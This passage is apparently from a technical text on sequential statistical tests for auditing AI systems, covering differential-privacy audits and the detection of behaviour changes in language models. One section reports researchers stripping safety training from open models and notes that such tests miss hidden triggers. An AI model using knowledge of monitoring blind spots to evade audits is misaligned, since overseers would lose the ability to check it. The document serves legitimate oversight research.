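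The usual objection to a Bayesian test concerns its error rates over repeated audits. Suppose an auditor believes that half of all agents have a 1% violation rate and half have a 24% rate, and fails an agent once the posterior probability of the 24% rate reaches 95%. If agents do come in these two types in equal numbers, at least 95% of the failed agents will have the 24% rate, whatever the stopping rule. But an agent with a rate of exactly 5%, which also satisfies the claim, has a 29% chance of being failed within 53 episodes, because each violation multiplies the odds against it by 24, while each compliant episode multiplies them by only 0.77.

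Grünwald and colleagues explain that a standard Bayesian guarantee holds on average over the prior, while an error level has to hold for every distribution in the null hypothesis. They show that both are possible because, under weak conditions, every prior on the faulty agents has a matching prior on the sound ones that makes the Bayes factor an e-value. If the faulty agents' rate is 24%, the matching prior puts all sound agents at exactly 5%, and the Bayes factor equals the capital from a constant bet of 4. Starting from even odds, the posterior reaches 95% when the capital reaches 19, so the false-alarm rate is at most 1/19, or 5.3%.

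The remaining dispute is about which average matters. A company that audits hundreds of similar agents and knows roughly how their violation rates vary has good reason to use that knowledge, but a regulator who must treat each developer fairly needs a limit on false accusations that doesn't depend on how other agents behave. The martingale test satisfies part of the Bayesian demand because its capital depends on the outcomes and the bets, but not on what the auditor would have done after different outcomes.

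### Savings in privacy audits

The largest published savings come from audits of *differential privacy*, a guarantee that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the distribution of a program's output. A number $\varepsilon$ limits this change, and smaller values are stricter. The auditor runs the program many times on each of two datasets that differ by one record, then tests whether the output distributions differ by more than $\varepsilon$ allows.

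González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues (2025), in *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, test this by betting. A function $f$, learned from earlier outputs, scores each new pair of outputs $X_t$ and $Y_t$, and the capital grows by the factor

$$1 + \lambda_t\bigl(f_t(X_t) - f_t(Y_t) - \tau\bigr),$$

where $\tau$ is the largest average difference that the privacy guarantee allows. They report that this reduces the number of samples needed from 50,000 to a few hundred. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, their test detected three of four faulty averaging programs in all 20 runs, with between 192 and 331 samples on average. It detected the fourth in 85% of runs, with about 1,140 samples. An earlier fixed-size test had missed two of the four faults even with 500,000 samples.

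Early stopping can't explain most of that difference. In the comparison by Grünwald and colleagues, it required about 20% fewer samples on average than a well-planned fixed test. González and colleagues also proved a tighter limit $\tau$, which makes violations easier to detect at any sample size. Auditors who don't know the size of a violation also tend to choose very large fixed samples. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (Kutta, Dunsche and colleagues, 2026) reports that these are often a hundred times larger than necessary. The reduction from 50,000 is therefore a saving over existing practice, and we can infer little from it about how a well-sized fixed test with the new limit would perform.

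The averages also exclude runs that detected nothing. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the test found one of the Gaussian faults in only 1 of 20 runs before reaching its cap of 5,000 samples. It raised no false alarms on the two sound programs, but 20 clean runs are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 14%.

Kutta and colleagues then cut the sample sizes further on two of the same faulty programs, using 1,000 runs for each setting.

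| Faulty program | Allowed change $\varepsilon$ | Average samples, González and colleagues | Average samples, Kutta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.01 | 264 | 61 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 562 | 72 |
| Laplace noise | 0.01 | 331 | 81 |
| Laplace noise | 0.1 | 920 | 115 |

Their method trains a classifier to tell the two sets of outputs apart and checks whether its errors are lower than the privacy guarantee permits. The test is sequential, but it compares the error estimates with the fluctuations of Brownian motion rather than using a martingale bound. Its 5% limit is therefore approximate and becomes more accurate with a larger initial sample. Kutta and colleagues consider 50 observations enough in practice. They caution that the two methods test different definitions of privacy and that the ranking could change for other programs. Still, a four- to eightfold gap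 between two sequential tests suggests that the choice of statistic can matter more than the choice between sequential and fixed designs.

Kutta and colleagues derive a theoretical bound on how many more samples a sequential test needs when the size of the violation is unknown. If the violation exceeds the limit by a small amount $\delta$, the best fixed test needs a number of samples proportional to $1/\delta^2$. Their sequential test does not require $\delta$ to be known in advance, and it needs at most about $\ln(1/\delta)$ times as many samples, up to a constant.

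They also applied it to a neural network trained with a privacy guarantee, using scores from up to 10,000 artificial records planted in the training data. When the claimed guarantee was far too strict, a few hundred scores were enough to refute it. Refuting a claim closer to the truth took just under 3,000 scores on average, and the test refuted an even closer one only about 35% of the time. All 250 repetitions resampled scores from a single training run, so they don't show how much results vary between runs.

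### Detecting a change in a language model

In October 2024, Richter and colleagues introduced a test that uses sequential betting to detect whether a language model's behaviour has changed from a reference version. They removed the safety training from three open models, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, saving ten altered versions of each, and compared the toxicity of each version's answers with that of the original model's. For the altered versions of Llama 3 closest to the original, the test detected the change almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and larger changes took fewer prompts. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false-alarm rate stayed below 4%. In a translation task, the test distinguished Llama 3 from a stronger multilingual model in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 examples.

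These results show that a few hundred prompts can be enough, but the main experiments don't include a fixed-size test for comparison, so they don't show whether the martingale test needs fewer prompts. Richter and colleagues also warn that their test is not designed to find isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that ordinary prompts never activate.

Richter and colleagues allow for a tolerance $\delta$ by dividing each factor by $e^\delta$. González and colleagues later divided by $1+\delta$ instead, which is smaller but still keeps the bet fair, so the capital is higher after every possible outcome. Over 1,000 prompts, this raises the capital by a factor of about 16 at the largest tolerance in the toxicity experiments, 0.076, and by less than 1% at the smallest, 0.0038. González and colleagues also adjust the size of the bet as results come in and prove a bound on the average time to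 detection, which the 2024 work lacked. The adaptive audits of Zhou and colleagues have since added the choice of what to test next.

### Which design suits which audit

The right design depends mainly on what the auditor knows before the first episode. The table assumes a "fail" verdict on the every-probe claim.

| Design | What the auditor may decide after seeing results | Main cost | Best suited to |
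|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample | The next probe, and stopping once the verdict is settled | No extension, and low power if the guess about the rate is wrong | A known suspect and a firm budget |
| Group-sequential test | The next probe, and stopping at planned looks | A fixed maximum length | Scheduled reviews of a long audit |
| Union bound | The next probe, stopping and extending | Very strict thresholds, unless looks are rare | A statistic with a valid p-value but no known martingale |
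| Exploration, then confirmation | Anything during exploration, nothing about the test during confirmation | Exploratory outcomes don't count | Informal or creative searches for failures |
| Bayesian posterior | The next probe, stopping and extending | No error limit for each individual agent, unless the prior is chosen for it | Many similar agents with well-known violation rates |
| Test martingale | The next probe, the next bet, stopping, extending and handing over | A larger maximum budget for the same power | An unknown suspect, rate or length |
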